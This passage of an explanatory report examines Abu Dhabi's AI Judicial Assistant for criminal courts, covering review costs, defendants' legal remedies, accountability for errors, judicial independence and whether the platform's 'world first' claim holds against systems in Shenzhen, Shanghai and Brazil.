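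Planting errors in drafts would measure $d$ most directly. Judges would review a mix of sound and deliberately altered drafts from closed cases, so nobody's liberty would depend on the result. Testers would count how many errors the judges caught and how many sound drafts the judges made worse. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, has published a proposal for a secure environment, controlled by the courts, where judges and staff can compare leading models and study their failures before widespread use. That environment would suit these tests.

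ADJD has announced part of one of these designs. Its drafts cite legal texts and earlier rulings, but it is unclear whether a judge can open them beside the draft. ADJD is not known to have announced that judges record their own view before seeing the draft, or that it tracks overrides, has a sample of cases decided again or plants errors. In June 2026 its AI committee reviewed plans to train judges, and the Pakistani experiment suggests that training can change how judges use such a tool.

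### What careful review costs

Careful checking uses up some of the time that the software saves. Suppose a judge needs an hour to decide a routine case and write the judgment, or 1,000 hours for 1,000 cases. If checking a draft takes 20 minutes, the total falls to 333 hours. Having the judge record a view before reading the draft might add 10 minutes a case, or 167 hours, and having other judges decide 50 of the cases again would add 50 hours. The court would still save 450 hours. But if proper checking takes 45 minutes because the judge has to read the whole file, the total with both safeguards is 967 hours, and the court saves only 33.

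Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi to launch world's first AI Judicial Platform* suggested in July that human sign-off could become "the bottleneck rather than the safeguard". Sign-off could easily be both. Once the software writes the drafts, the judge's review will be the slowest step, and a court that has promised faster justice will be tempted to shorten it.

Some uses of AI still save time after a judge has carefully checked the output. Rodriguez told Wu that AI instantly produces case timelines that used to take his clerks 30 minutes to an hour. A judge can check the dates against the documents fairly quickly, and a timeline contains no recommended verdict.

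The software may also do more good than harm in routine cases. A small fine raises few legal questions, an error usually does limited harm, and judges could spend the time they save on contested cases. Delay harms people too, especially defendants in custody. This argument is stronger in Pakistan than in Abu Dhabi, whose courts are already fast. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and over two million pending cases.

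It also depends on recognising which cases are routine. Omar's case looked routine until someone read the message. A sensible compromise would be a quick review where the penalty is a small fine and a court can easily reverse a mistake, and the full procedure wherever prison is possible, as in Sami's case.

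## Which rules apply and what a defendant can do

Judges will sign some drafts that are wrong, and a defendant convicted on one has to rely on the general rules of criminal procedure. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice found no UAE legislation on the use of AI in criminal or court proceedings as of March 2026, and neither the government nor ADJD is known to have introduced any since. ADJD may have internal rules for its judges, but it has not published any.

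### The UAE's own rules on AI

The information technology part of the Criminal Procedures Law of 2022 deals mainly with remote hearings. It requires users to follow existing information-security policies and doesn't mention AI. The law's ordinary rules on evidence, reasons and appeals apply to a judgment whether software or a clerk drafted it.

The UAE's AI Ethics Principles & Guidelines are closer to the Judicial Assistant's work. A federal minister issued them in 2022 for companies and public bodies. The guidelines class criminal convictions as "critical decisions" and advise that people make the final decision, with AI assisting. They also recommend that systems informing significant decisions be traceable, so that someone can find the main factors behind a result. They call for investigation and redress where AI causes harm.

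ADJD has promised that a judge or prosecutor decides, which matches the first piece of advice. It has not announced anything on traceability or redress, which would help a defendant more. The guidelines are voluntary, so a defendant can't ask a court to enforce them.

Two later documents aren't binding either. A 2023 guideline on AI in government services mentions bail decisions as one use and recommends recording the data and factors a system relies on. The Charter for the Development and Use of AI, from July 2024, has 12 principles, including human oversight to correct errors and transparency about how systems reach decisions.

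The data-protection law of 2021 lets people object to decisions made solely by automated processing (Article 18) and entitles them to information about such decisions (Article 13), but according to the Oxford survey it covers only private bodies and excludes personal data held by judicial authorities. A tenant whose landlord opens an enforcement file through ADJD's automated service therefore can't use Article 18. Someone convicted with the Judicial Assistant's help couldn't use it even without the exclusion, because a judge signs the decision, so it isn't solely automated.

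Two new texts appeared within days of the platform's start. One is the Abu Dhabi Declaration, which a UN congress on crime prevention adopted in Abu Dhabi on 26 September 2026. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, it supports responsible use of AI in justice, with transparency, accountability and human oversight. It sets political priorities for five years, but declarations of this kind don't give a defendant anything to rely on in court.

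The UAE's justice minister then launched guiding principles on AI for law firms, Emarat Al Youm reported on 29 September. The minister said that lawyers remain professionally responsible when they use AI and that its output needs review. The principles, which cover defence lawyers in Abu Dhabi, came one day after the judges there received the Judicial Assistant, but no comparable public text exists for the judges.

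HSF Kramer expects the UAE to address privacy, transparency and bias as the platform develops. Addressing them over time is reasonable for a scheduling tool, but it does little to help someone sentenced in the first phase.

### What the defendant would know

Suppose in another version of the invented assault case, Omar refuses to settle. According to the medical report, he couldn't work for 3 days. The software mistakes a speck of dirt after the 3 for an Arabic zero and reads 30. Because the heavier assault provision applies above 20 days, the Judicial Assistant recommends 18 months in prison. The judge signs the draft, even though the maximum for the real injury is one year.

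Sami would probably not be told that software wrote the draft. In March 2026 the UAE had no public law or guidance on whether courts and prosecutors must disclose their use of AI to litigants and their lawyers. ADJD has said that the tool covers "specific types" of case but has not listed them, so Sami's lawyer can only guess whether this case is one of them.

The Dubai International Financial Centre's courts issued guidance on disclosure in 2023. It advises that everyone in a case, including the court, should know about AI-generated content. But it concerns civil cases and is written for the parties and their lawyers. It isn't binding even on them, and it has no force in ADJD's courts.

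Sami's lawyer has a good argument for access to the recommendation if ADJD keeps it in the case file. If ADJD treats it as a private note to the judge, like a memo from an assistant, the lawyer probably has none, because judges' deliberations are confidential.

A rule of UAE criminal procedure that bars judges from basing a judgment on evidence the parties had no chance to see at the hearing could help him. A recommendation isn't normally evidence, since it only comments on the file, but this one in effect added a fact, because the 30 days appear nowhere in the file. The argument would be stronger still if the judge had seen the software's advice to the prosecutor and the defence had not, because one side would then have put something before the court that the other couldn't answer.

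There are fair arguments against full disclosure. Courts don't usually publish clerks' drafts, and lawyers might fill their appeals with complaints about the software instead of the case. Judges might be less willing to test an argument on the tool if the defence could read the exchange later.

But the comparison with a clerk is weak, because a clerk's misunderstanding affects only one judge's cases and a fault in the Judicial Assistant can affect every court and prosecutor that uses it. If ten lawyers each knew that AI had drafted their client's judgment, they could compare the judgments and discover, for example, that the software misreads medical reports. A short notice that AI was used, with a list of the documents and authorities it relied on, would allow this without exposing the judge's deliberations.

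### Grounds for appeal

A convicted defendant in the UAE normally has 15 days to appeal. The court of appeal can re-examine both the facts and the law, and it can't make the sentence harsher if only the defendant appeals. The Court of Cassation then reviews points of law. It can overturn a judgment for misapplying the law, for a procedural fault that affected the result or for inadequate reasons.

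Sami doesn't need to know about the AI to win this appeal. The judgment states that Omar was unfit for work for 30 days, and the medical report says 3. Sami's lawyer can show the court both documents. If the court of appeal missed the mistake, the Court of Cassation could still act, since a judgment that contradicts the documents in the file is legally defective.

An invented precedent in the draft is a less certain ground for appeal, because the appeal court can remove the citation and still uphold the conviction if the statute supports it. This is often the right result, since earlier rulings rarely bind judges in the UAE. The lawyer also has to discover that the ruling doesn't exist, which is hard when many real rulings are unpublished.

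An error is hardest to appeal when it leaves no trace in the judgment. Suppose the software reads the report correctly and recommends eight months. The judge would have chosen two months without it, but eight seems reasonable and is within the one-year limit, so the judge imposes it and gives convincing reasons. Sami can argue that eight months is too harsh, but he can't show that the recommendation influenced the judge.

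If records of how the judge used the tool showed that the draft was open for 40 seconds before the judge signed, Sami's lawyer could argue that no judge had really decided the case. The UAE's constitution makes judges subject only to the law and their own conscience, and Aletihad reported in September that the final decision belongs to the member of the judicial authority. But it is unclear whether ADJD keeps such records, and no published rule entitles a defendant to them.

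An appeal is also a weaker check if the appeal judges use the same software. ADJD has given the tool to "the criminal courts" without specifying which levels. If the court of appeal received the same eight-month recommendation, its agreement with the trial court would be little evidence that the sentence was right. ADJD could avoid this problem by keeping the tool out of appeals, or by requiring appeal judges to reach a provisional view before using it.

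Prosecutors' decisions need a separate remedy, because many never reach a judge. A person who receives a prosecutor's written order to pay a fine can object and have the case heard in court. Many people would rather pay a small fine than object, so errors in these orders could go unnoticed for a long time.

Victims are in a worse position than defendants. According to the Oxford survey, they have no standing as litigants in UAE criminal proceedings, which the prosecution conducts alone. In the version of the case where Sami threatened Omar into settling, the mistaken draft ends the prosecution. Omar can't appeal, and Sami has no reason to. Omar could complain to the prosecution, but its analysis may also have come from the Judicial Assistant. He could still claim compensation in the civil courts.

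No reported UAE case had tested any of these arguments by March 2026. The Oxford survey found no reported UAE case in which anyone had formally reviewed an AI system used by the courts or in criminal justice.

### Who answers for an error

The judge who signs a judgment is legally responsible for it, even if another person or an AI system drafted it. If the judgment contains a mistake, a higher court usually corrects it and the judge pays no damages. UAE law allows personal claims against judges and prosecutors only in narrow circumstances, such as fraud or gross professional error. This protection is justified because a judge who could be sued over every mistake would be afraid to acquit or convict anyone controversial.

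Signing a judgment that cites an invented ruling might count as a gross error. A judge could reply that ADJD supplied the tool, described it as accurate and expected the court to work faster. Both positions are arguable, and no UAE court is known to have decided between them.

Sami would find it even harder to claim against the developer. ADJD may be able to claim against a supplier under their contract, but Sami isn't a party to that contract, and ADJD has not publicly named the company. He would also have to prove that the software caused his sentence, even though a judge approved it.

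By contrast, the Court of First Instance of ADGM, the emirate's financial free zone, has already ordered a law firm to pay AED 282,508 (about $77,000) for relying on legal authorities that did not exist. The citations, in the 2025 civil case *Arabyads Holding Limited v Gulrez Alam Marghoob Alam*, looked like AI hallucinations. The court held that lawyers who use AI must still check that their sources exist.

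The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice sees the case as a sign of how UAE courts are likely to treat AI-generated material, including in criminal cases. That is plausible for material that lawyers file, but the case is much weaker evidence about judges' use of such material. ADJD's courts are separate from ADGM's and don't have to follow their decisions. The payment was also required by a wasted-costs order, which makes lawyers cover costs caused by their improper or careless conduct. A court can't make such an order against a judge for how they wrote a judgment.

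The principle behind the decision would be easy for ADJD to adopt, though. It could require judges and prosecutors to confirm, before signing a draft, that they have opened every authority it cites. Without such a rule, a firm that cites an invented ruling to a judge may lose a large sum, but when a judge cites one against a defendant, the defendant can hope at most for a corrected judgment.

### What standards elsewhere require

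UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, published its Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals in December 2025. Their advice to courts and individual judges includes being open about the use of AI, keeping humans responsible for decisions and letting the people affected contest the results. As of March 2026, the UAE had not adopted the guidelines as a binding standard. They could still be a useful checklist for ADJD, which wouldn't need a new law to follow them.

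Delegates raised similar points at a preparatory meeting before the Abu Dhabi congress. According to a United Nations draft report of the meeting, several speakers stressed the presumption of innocence and the right of defence when criminal courts use technology. Speakers also asked for human oversight and explainability. Explainability is the more demanding request, because a judge can oversee a system without being able to explain its recommendation.

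The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is much stricter than either text because it is law. Its list of high-risk systems includes AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. The Judicial Assistant would very probably fit this description if a court in the EU used it. The Act exempts some minor tasks, such as preparatory work that doesn't materially influence the outcome, but recommending a decision is meant to influence it.

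The duties for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for court tools and other stand-alone high-risk systems. A defendant in Paris therefore can't rely on them yet either.

| Question | ADJD's criminal courts | EU AI Act, once the duties apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must the defendant be told about the AI? | No public rule | Yes |
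| Can the defendant get an explanation? | The judgment must give reasons | Yes, including the AI's role in the decision |
| Must the system keep logs? | No public rule | Yes |
| Must the developer show that the system is accurate enough? | No public rule | Yes |
| Must the design address automation bias? | No public rule | Yes, as part of human oversight |
| Must a public body assess the effect on people's rights before using it? | No public rule | Yes |

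Under the Act, developers of court tools can generally assess their own compliance, so a defendant may have to trust a company's paperwork. A right to an explanation is also less useful if the explanation comes from a language model that can't reliably give the reasons for its recommendation. But logs and a notice would solve much of Sami's problem, because he would know that AI had helped with his sentence and his lawyer would know which records to ask for.

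The UAE has few international obligations that could fill the gap. It has not joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on fair trials, but it has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the Oxford survey lists as possibly relevant to AI in court. A 16-year-old defendant may therefore be able to make an argument under that treaty that an adult could not.

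### Who controls the tool

Judicial independence protects defendants from outside pressure on the person deciding their case. Software that recommends decisions creates a new way to apply such pressure, because whoever controls its instructions can change the advice every judge receives.

Suppose an update lengthened the recommended sentence by one month in 1,000 cases, and judges followed the change in half of them. Defendants would spend 500 more months in prison in total, even though parliament had not changed the law and nobody had told a judge what to do. The change might even be accidental, for instance if the developer switched to a newer model that happened to recommend longer sentences.

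The UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, Margaret Satterthwaite, examined AI in judicial systems in a 2025 report to the General Assembly. She recognised possible benefits, but argued that courts shouldn't adopt AI without carefully assessing its harms and whether a less risky solution would work. She also wanted the judiciary itself to decide whether and how to use AI, because dependence on the executive or private companies could weaken judicial independence.

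Abu Dhabi only partly meets that standard. Al Abri chairs the steering committee, as Aletihad reported, so the courts' own administration leads the project. But its partner is the Department of Government Enablement (2025), which also leads the emirate's "AI-native government" programme. In June 2026 the courts' AI committee discussed closer cooperation with that department and support for the government's AI initiatives, according to Gulf News' *New digital systems automate prosecutions, travel bans and enforcement procedures*. A court would find it harder to slow down or stop a tool that isn't working if the tool also counted towards a government target.

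ADJD's chairman, Sheikh Mansour, is also a member of the executive, as a deputy prime minister. In September Al Abri described the first phase as carrying out the sheikh's "direct instructions" to keep modernising the judicial system, Emarat Al Youm reported. There is no evidence that anyone in government has used the platform to influence a case. Ministries run court computers in many countries too, but a case-management system doesn't propose verdicts, so its owner has much less influence over the results.

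Who controls the data about judges may matter even more than who controls the model. In June ADJD's AI committee discussed digital dashboards and interactive court reports with "accurate performance indicators", according to Al Bayan. The article doesn't connect these tools with the Judicial Assistant or explain what the indicators measure. But the Assistant could easily record how often each judge rejects its advice and how long each review takes. A manager could use such figures to pressure a judge who disagrees with it too often.

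Judges with insecure jobs are the most exposed to this pressure. Many judges in the UAE, including in Abu Dhabi's courts, are foreigners on renewable contracts. The US State Department has repeatedly argued in its human rights reports that this weakens their independence, since they may have to leave the country if they lose their posts. Gabriela Knaul, an earlier UN Special Rapporteur, raised the same problem after visiting the UAE in 2014 and reported that the executive pressured judges and prosecutors. The government has responded, including in its reports to the UN Human Rights Council, that the constitution guarantees judicial independence.

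The best-known recent criticism concerns the federal courts. In July 2024 the Abu Dhabi Federal Court of Appeal convicted 53 people of terrorism-related charges in a mass trial and sentenced 43 of them to life in prison. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International called the trial unfair, while the authorities said the defendants had received their legal rights. Despite its name, that court isn't part of ADJD. The federal courts have their own judicial council, which the justice minister chairs, according to Al Bayan. The trial is therefore poor evidence of how ADJD's judges handle an ordinary assault or theft. The criticism of foreign judges' contracts applies to both systems.

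Some lawyers in the UAE have doubts about the technology. The day before the platform started, Emarat Al Youm published interviews with lawyers and academics who welcomed AI as an aid in court but said it would not replace judges or lawyers. Its headline listed their fears as deceptive eloquence, algorithmic bias and leaked secrets. Scottish Legal News' *UAE launches world's first fully integrated AI-powered judicial platform* reports similar concerns from unnamed legal experts, who say the platform needs safeguards, including judicial independence.

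ADJD could protect its judges' independence while still using the tool. A panel of sitting judges could approve every change to the model and its instructions, and test each new version on the same closed cases before courts used it. ADJD could also withhold figures on individual judges' use of the software from anyone who decides on their promotion or contract, and publish only totals for each court.

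## Whether the platform is the first of its kind

ADJD called the platform "the world's first integrated system of its kind" in July and repeated the description in September, when the first tool began operating. It has not explained what "integrated" means or which other systems it compared the platform with. Courts in China had already been using AI to recommend sentences and draft judgments for years, so the claim is true only if one reads "integrated system of its kind" narrowly.

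### How the claim changed as it spread

The July wording comes from the WAM text that Aletihad printed. In September, Emarat Al Youm used the Arabic word *mutakamila*, which can mean "complete" as well as "integrated". An Arabic reader might therefore expect a system that covers all of a court's work, while an English reader might expect one whose parts are joined together.

Some reports left out that word. In July, Emarat Al Youm had called the platform the first of its kind in the world. Life.ru's headline announced the world's first judicial AI, and the headline of *Les Émirats lancent la première plateforme judiciaire d'intelligence artificielle au monde* (2026), published on 4 August in the Moroccan daily Le Matin, called it the world's first judicial AI platform. Both headlines are wrong, because Shanghai's criminal courts had a judicial AI system by 2019.

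MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East was more careful, attributing the claim to officials and noting that it was unverified. Scottish Legal News stated the claim as fact in its headline but attributed it to the UAE in the article. According to the article, the UAE meant that other countries had AI for legal research and court administration, but none had joined several AI functions in a single judicial system. That version is specific enough to check, and a system in Shenzhen, China, disproves it.

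### What Abu Dhabi had running

The table separates what ADJD had in operation on 28 September 2026 from what it had only planned.

| Part of the claim | In operation | Planned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stages of a case | Analysing the case, deciding, writing the judgment | The "full judicial workflow" |
| Functions joined in one system | Analysis, recommendation, drafting with citations | A suite of tools that ADJD has not listed |
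| Recommending outcomes | Yes | No details |
| Types of case | Specific types of criminal case | The rest of the courts' work |
| Official deployment | Public prosecution and criminal courts | Other courts |
| Share of courts or cases | Not published | No target published |

The Judicial Assistant combines several functions, as Aletihad described. But ADJD has not announced that the tool exchanges data with the department's older services for filing requests and enforcing judgments, or that it does anything during a hearing. So when ADJD claimed a world first for a whole platform in September, it had announced only one working tool.

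### The system in Shenzhen

Shenzhen's Intermediate People's Court launched a trial system built on a large language model in June 2024, more than two years before the Judicial Assistant. Hong Kong's legislature received a briefing on it before some of its members visited the city. The briefing, the Legislative Council Secretariat's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), counts 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases. It describes five modules, which:

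- check whether a new case meets the requirements for filing
- organise the case file so that the judge can read it faster
- prepare the hearing with an analysis, the relevant rules and an outline
- draft the judgment from key information that the judge has confirmed
- connect the stages of the case and monitor them

The software also works during the hearing. Fu Luqi, a senior judge, told Xinhua that it had detected inconsistencies between loan agreements and interest rates, which prompted further questions. A long dispute then ended in a single hearing, according to *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*. This is one judge's favourable example, but it describes a function that ADJD has not announced.

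By March 2025, judges had used the system to read 170,000 case files and draft 160,000 documents. The Shenzhen Institute of Big Data, which works with the court, puts the total at over 600,000 cases in its *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*. Zheng reported in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that, according to the court, dozens more Chinese cities will now introduce the system.

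Shenzhen's system differs from Abu Dhabi's in who proposes the outcome. In Shenzhen, the software points out doubtful matters, the judge decides, and the software then drafts a judgment reaching that result. Liu and Li (2025) found the same order when they studied the court for *How do judges use large language models?*. They described the court's use of the system as arguably the first systematic use of a language model by any court to generate judicial opinions.

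Liu and Li predicted that this order would last however much AI improved, because the judge remains accountable. Abu Dhabi's tool already seems to depart from it by recommending a decision, even though ADJD also holds the judge responsible.

Letting the judge decide first may not be safe. Liu and Li argue that a model that writes reasons for whatever the judge has decided may reinforce the judge's mistakes. In the invented assault case, a Shenzhen judge who wrongly accepted Omar's settlement would receive a well-written explanation of why it was valid. Although an experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence for this effect, the possibility is a reason to be cautious about having judges record a provisional view before they see a draft. Doing so would protect them from anchoring on the software's answer, but it would help less if the software then adapted its reasons to their view.

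### China's rule that AI may only assist

Under guidance that China's Supreme People's Court issued in 2022, AI may not decide a case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Responsibility stays with the person who decides. The guidance isn't an enforceable regulation, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *China*, part of the same Oxford series as the survey of the UAE. The guidance doesn't specify whether courts must tell litigants that they have used AI.

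Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reported that the court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated the principle in March 2026 and called for "steady" and "prudent" development. Six months earlier, Liu Guixiang, another judge of the court, had warned of bias, a lack of transparency and leaks of private information, according to *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts* (Yoo, 2025).

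In May 2026 the Shenzhen court and its academic partners extended the rule to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps. Their guidelines forbid courts to delegate the power to decide or approve anything to an agent. Meng and Liu (2026), in *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, the Chinese text, warn that judges' core powers could otherwise become hollow. (The second drafter appears to be the Liu who had earlier studied the court with Li.)

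ADJD's promise of human supervision is therefore not new. Courts that use the same words can also protect people to different degrees. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, compared Chinese courts with those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They argue that "transparency" in the three common-law countries helps the parties challenge the use of AI, while in China it lets supervisory authorities see what a court is doing. ADJD has so far published too little to help a defendant challenge its use of AI.

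### Other systems that recommend or draft

Shanghai's 206 System does the work most similar to the Judicial Assistant's. The city's High People's Court developed it with the company iFlyTek for criminal cases. It checks whether the required evidence is in the file, analyses the facts, and recommends the applicable law and a sentence to judges and prosecutors. More than 400 court, prosecution and police officials advised the programmers. The system is now in its fourth version, and courts or prosecutors in Anhui, Guizhou, Henan and several other places have adopted similar ones.

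Hainan, an island province of China, may have combined the Judicial Assistant's main functions before Abu Dhabi did. Its High People's Court uses AI to extract the facts of a case and help draft the judgment. The Blavatnik School also lists Hainan among the places introducing software that recommends criminal sentences, but does not specify whether this is the same program.

A court in Suzhou tried using generative AI to draft rulings on loans, labour disputes and housing leases in the second half of 2023, before Shenzhen launched its system. The Asia Business Daily's *A Country Where AI Writes Court Rulings* reported that the court claimed 70% accuracy. That could mean that 70% of the drafts were right, leaving judges to find and correct the other 30%, or that 70% of the statements in each draft were right, in which case nearly every draft would have needed correction.

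Brazil has many tools instead of one platform. Its National Justice Council (CNJ), which oversees court administration, listed 157 AI projects in its *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025). Of these, 82 used generative AI to produce text such as summaries and draft decisions.

The council set the rules in CNJ's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). Generative AI may draft a judicial decision, but a judge must check and revise the draft and remains fully responsible for the decision, according to the Brazilian newspaper Tribuna de Minas. CNJ also requires people to take part in and supervise every stage of developing and introducing a system. Unlike ADJD, CNJ has published its rules, so defendants in Brazil can read what judges are required to do.

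Brazil also had an early language-model system that recommends outcomes. *INACIA* (Pereira, Airosa and Mitchell, 2024) describes software for the Federal Court of Accounts, which audits public spending. The software extracts information, checks whether a case is admissible, assesses whether the claim is plausible and whether delay would be dangerous, and then generates recommendations. But this court doesn't try crimes, and the paper reports a test on sample cases, which is weaker evidence of use than Shenzhen's case numbers.

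Estonia doesn't belong on the list, because its justice ministry said in 2022 that it was not developing a "robot judge" for small claims. *Wired* had reported in 2019 that the country was planning one, and many articles have repeated the story.

### Where the claim holds and where it fails

| System | Date | What it does | Recommends an outcome? | Cases | Published scale or results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
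| Abu Dhabi, first phase | September 2026 | Analysis, recommendation, drafting | Yes | Specific types of criminal case | None |
| Abu Dhabi, full plan | About March 2028 | Full judicial workflow | Yes, at least in criminal cases | All the courts' work | None |
| Shenzhen | June 2024 | Filing, file review, hearings, drafting | No; the draft follows the judge's decision | Civil, administrative and criminal | Over 600,000 cases; 50% more cases per judge in 2025 |
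| Shanghai 206 | By 2019 | Evidence checks, analysis, finding the law | Yes, including sentences | Criminal | Similar systems in at least seven other places |
| Hainan | By August 2025 | Fact extraction, drafting | Sentences, perhaps in a separate program | At least criminal | Drafting time for judgments cut by 70% |
| Suzhou | 2023 (pilot) | Drafting | Not reported | Loans, labour, leases | 70% accuracy |
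| Brazil's courts | Mostly since 2024 | Many separate tools, some for drafting | Varies | Varies | 157 projects |
| INACIA, Brazil | 2024 | Analysis in stages, recommendation | Yes | Audit cases | Tests on sample cases |

The claim is false if "integrated" means that one system joins several functions or covers many stages of a case. Shenzhen's system did both in 2024, for more kinds of case than Abu Dhabi's first phase covers. The claim is also false if it means that the platform is the first official system to draft judgments or to recommend outcomes in criminal cases.

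More narrowly, the Judicial Assistant could be the first officially deployed tool built on a language model that both recommends the decision and drafts the judgment, for prosecutors as well as criminal judges. None of the other systems clearly does all of that. But ADJD has not confirmed that the tool uses a language model, and Hainan's software may have combined recommending and drafting by older methods. Shenzhen may also have added recommendations when it upgraded its system to several cooperating agents, since its guidelines forbid delegating decisions to them but don't rule out asking them for advice.

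With enough conditions, any system can be described as the first of its kind. The conditions in this claim do describe a real difference between the platform and the Shenzhen court's software, but that difference isn't obviously an advantage. The Shenzhen court could have built its software to propose outcomes, but chose to make it follow the judge's decision.

ADJD's full plan is more ambitious. It would put the prosecution and every ADJD court on one platform that covers each stage of a case. That platform might well have no equal when it is finished, but it doesn't exist yet, and Shenzhen's system is spreading in the meantime.

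### Speed, uptake and problems elsewhere

Nearly all the figures on speed come from the courts themselves. Shenzhen's court says that each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, up 50% from about 495 in 2024. The 2025 average for the whole province of Guangdong was 483, close to Shenzhen's 2024 level but far below its 2025 level. This is some evidence that Shenzhen did something the rest of the province didn't.

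The starting figure is uncertain, though. In late 2024 Xinhua reported that Shenzhen's 1,173 judges handled over 700,000 cases a year, or nearly 600 each. An increase from that level to 744 would be about a quarter. The two reports may use different counts, such as cases received and cases closed.

A judge who works 2,000 hours a year has about 4 hours per case with 495 cases and 2.7 hours with 744. The court says the system cut document preparation from an hour to under five minutes. Even if that saved 55 minutes in every case, the judge would have to save another 26 minutes in other ways. Faster reading of files, shorter hearings or less careful thought could explain the difference, and the court's figures can't show which.

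The court also reported that cases closed 38 days sooner on average and that the appeal rate fell by 24%. Abu Dhabi can't expect to save that much time, because its average case at first instance takes barely more than 38 days. The fall in appeals is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the system also helps mediators settle disputes, and people who settle have little reason to appeal.

The independent evidence is more limited. Liu and Li studied how judges used the Shenzhen system, but they do not report in their abstract whether it saved time. The randomised experiment in Pakistan is better evidence that such tools save time because, unlike the Shenzhen figures, it had a comparison group.

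Uptake figures also need careful reading. By late 2024, Shenzhen's courts had used the system in 95% of civil, commercial and administrative cases. But by March 2025, judges had used it to read only 170,000 files, while the courts would have handled over 500,000 cases of all kinds since the launch. In some of the 95%, the system may therefore have done only a small task, such as a check at filing. Chen reported in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that China's top court once said AI had a role in every verdict. A search for similar cases could count as such a role.

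National figures are even less clear. Sprick (2026), in *AI for China's Courts*, cites a 2023 report that 91% of Chinese courts used smart sentencing tools and 98% used generative AI. The 98% figure is hard to believe if "generative AI" has its current meaning, because Suzhou was still running a pilot that year. The report may have counted programs that fill in templates.

In Brazil, 128 of the 157 projects on the council's list began in 2024 or 2025. The council had counted 140 projects in 2023, but only 29 on the new list began by then. Either the council changed how it counts projects or most of the earlier ones ended, which would suggest that courts find it easier to start using these tools than to keep using them.

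Sprick also reports that language models tested on LawBench, a Chinese test of legal AI, predicted criminal sentences remarkably well but did much worse when they had to cite or apply specific articles of law. This weakness matters for Abu Dhabi because a draft could propose an ordinary sentence but base it on the wrong article. Newer models would probably do better, but there are no public results for the Supreme People's Court's own model.

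Another problem is pressure on judges to agree with the AI. Sprick warns that judges may welcome its advice in difficult cases because it makes them feel they share the responsibility. In Jiangsu province, the high court's software compares the judge's sentence with the one it predicted and issues a warning if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. The warning could catch a typing error or an unfair sentence, but it could also discourage a judge who has noticed something unusual in the file from departing from the prediction. ADJD has not announced a similar function, but a tool that recommends decisions already produces the output that such a function would compare with the judge's decision.
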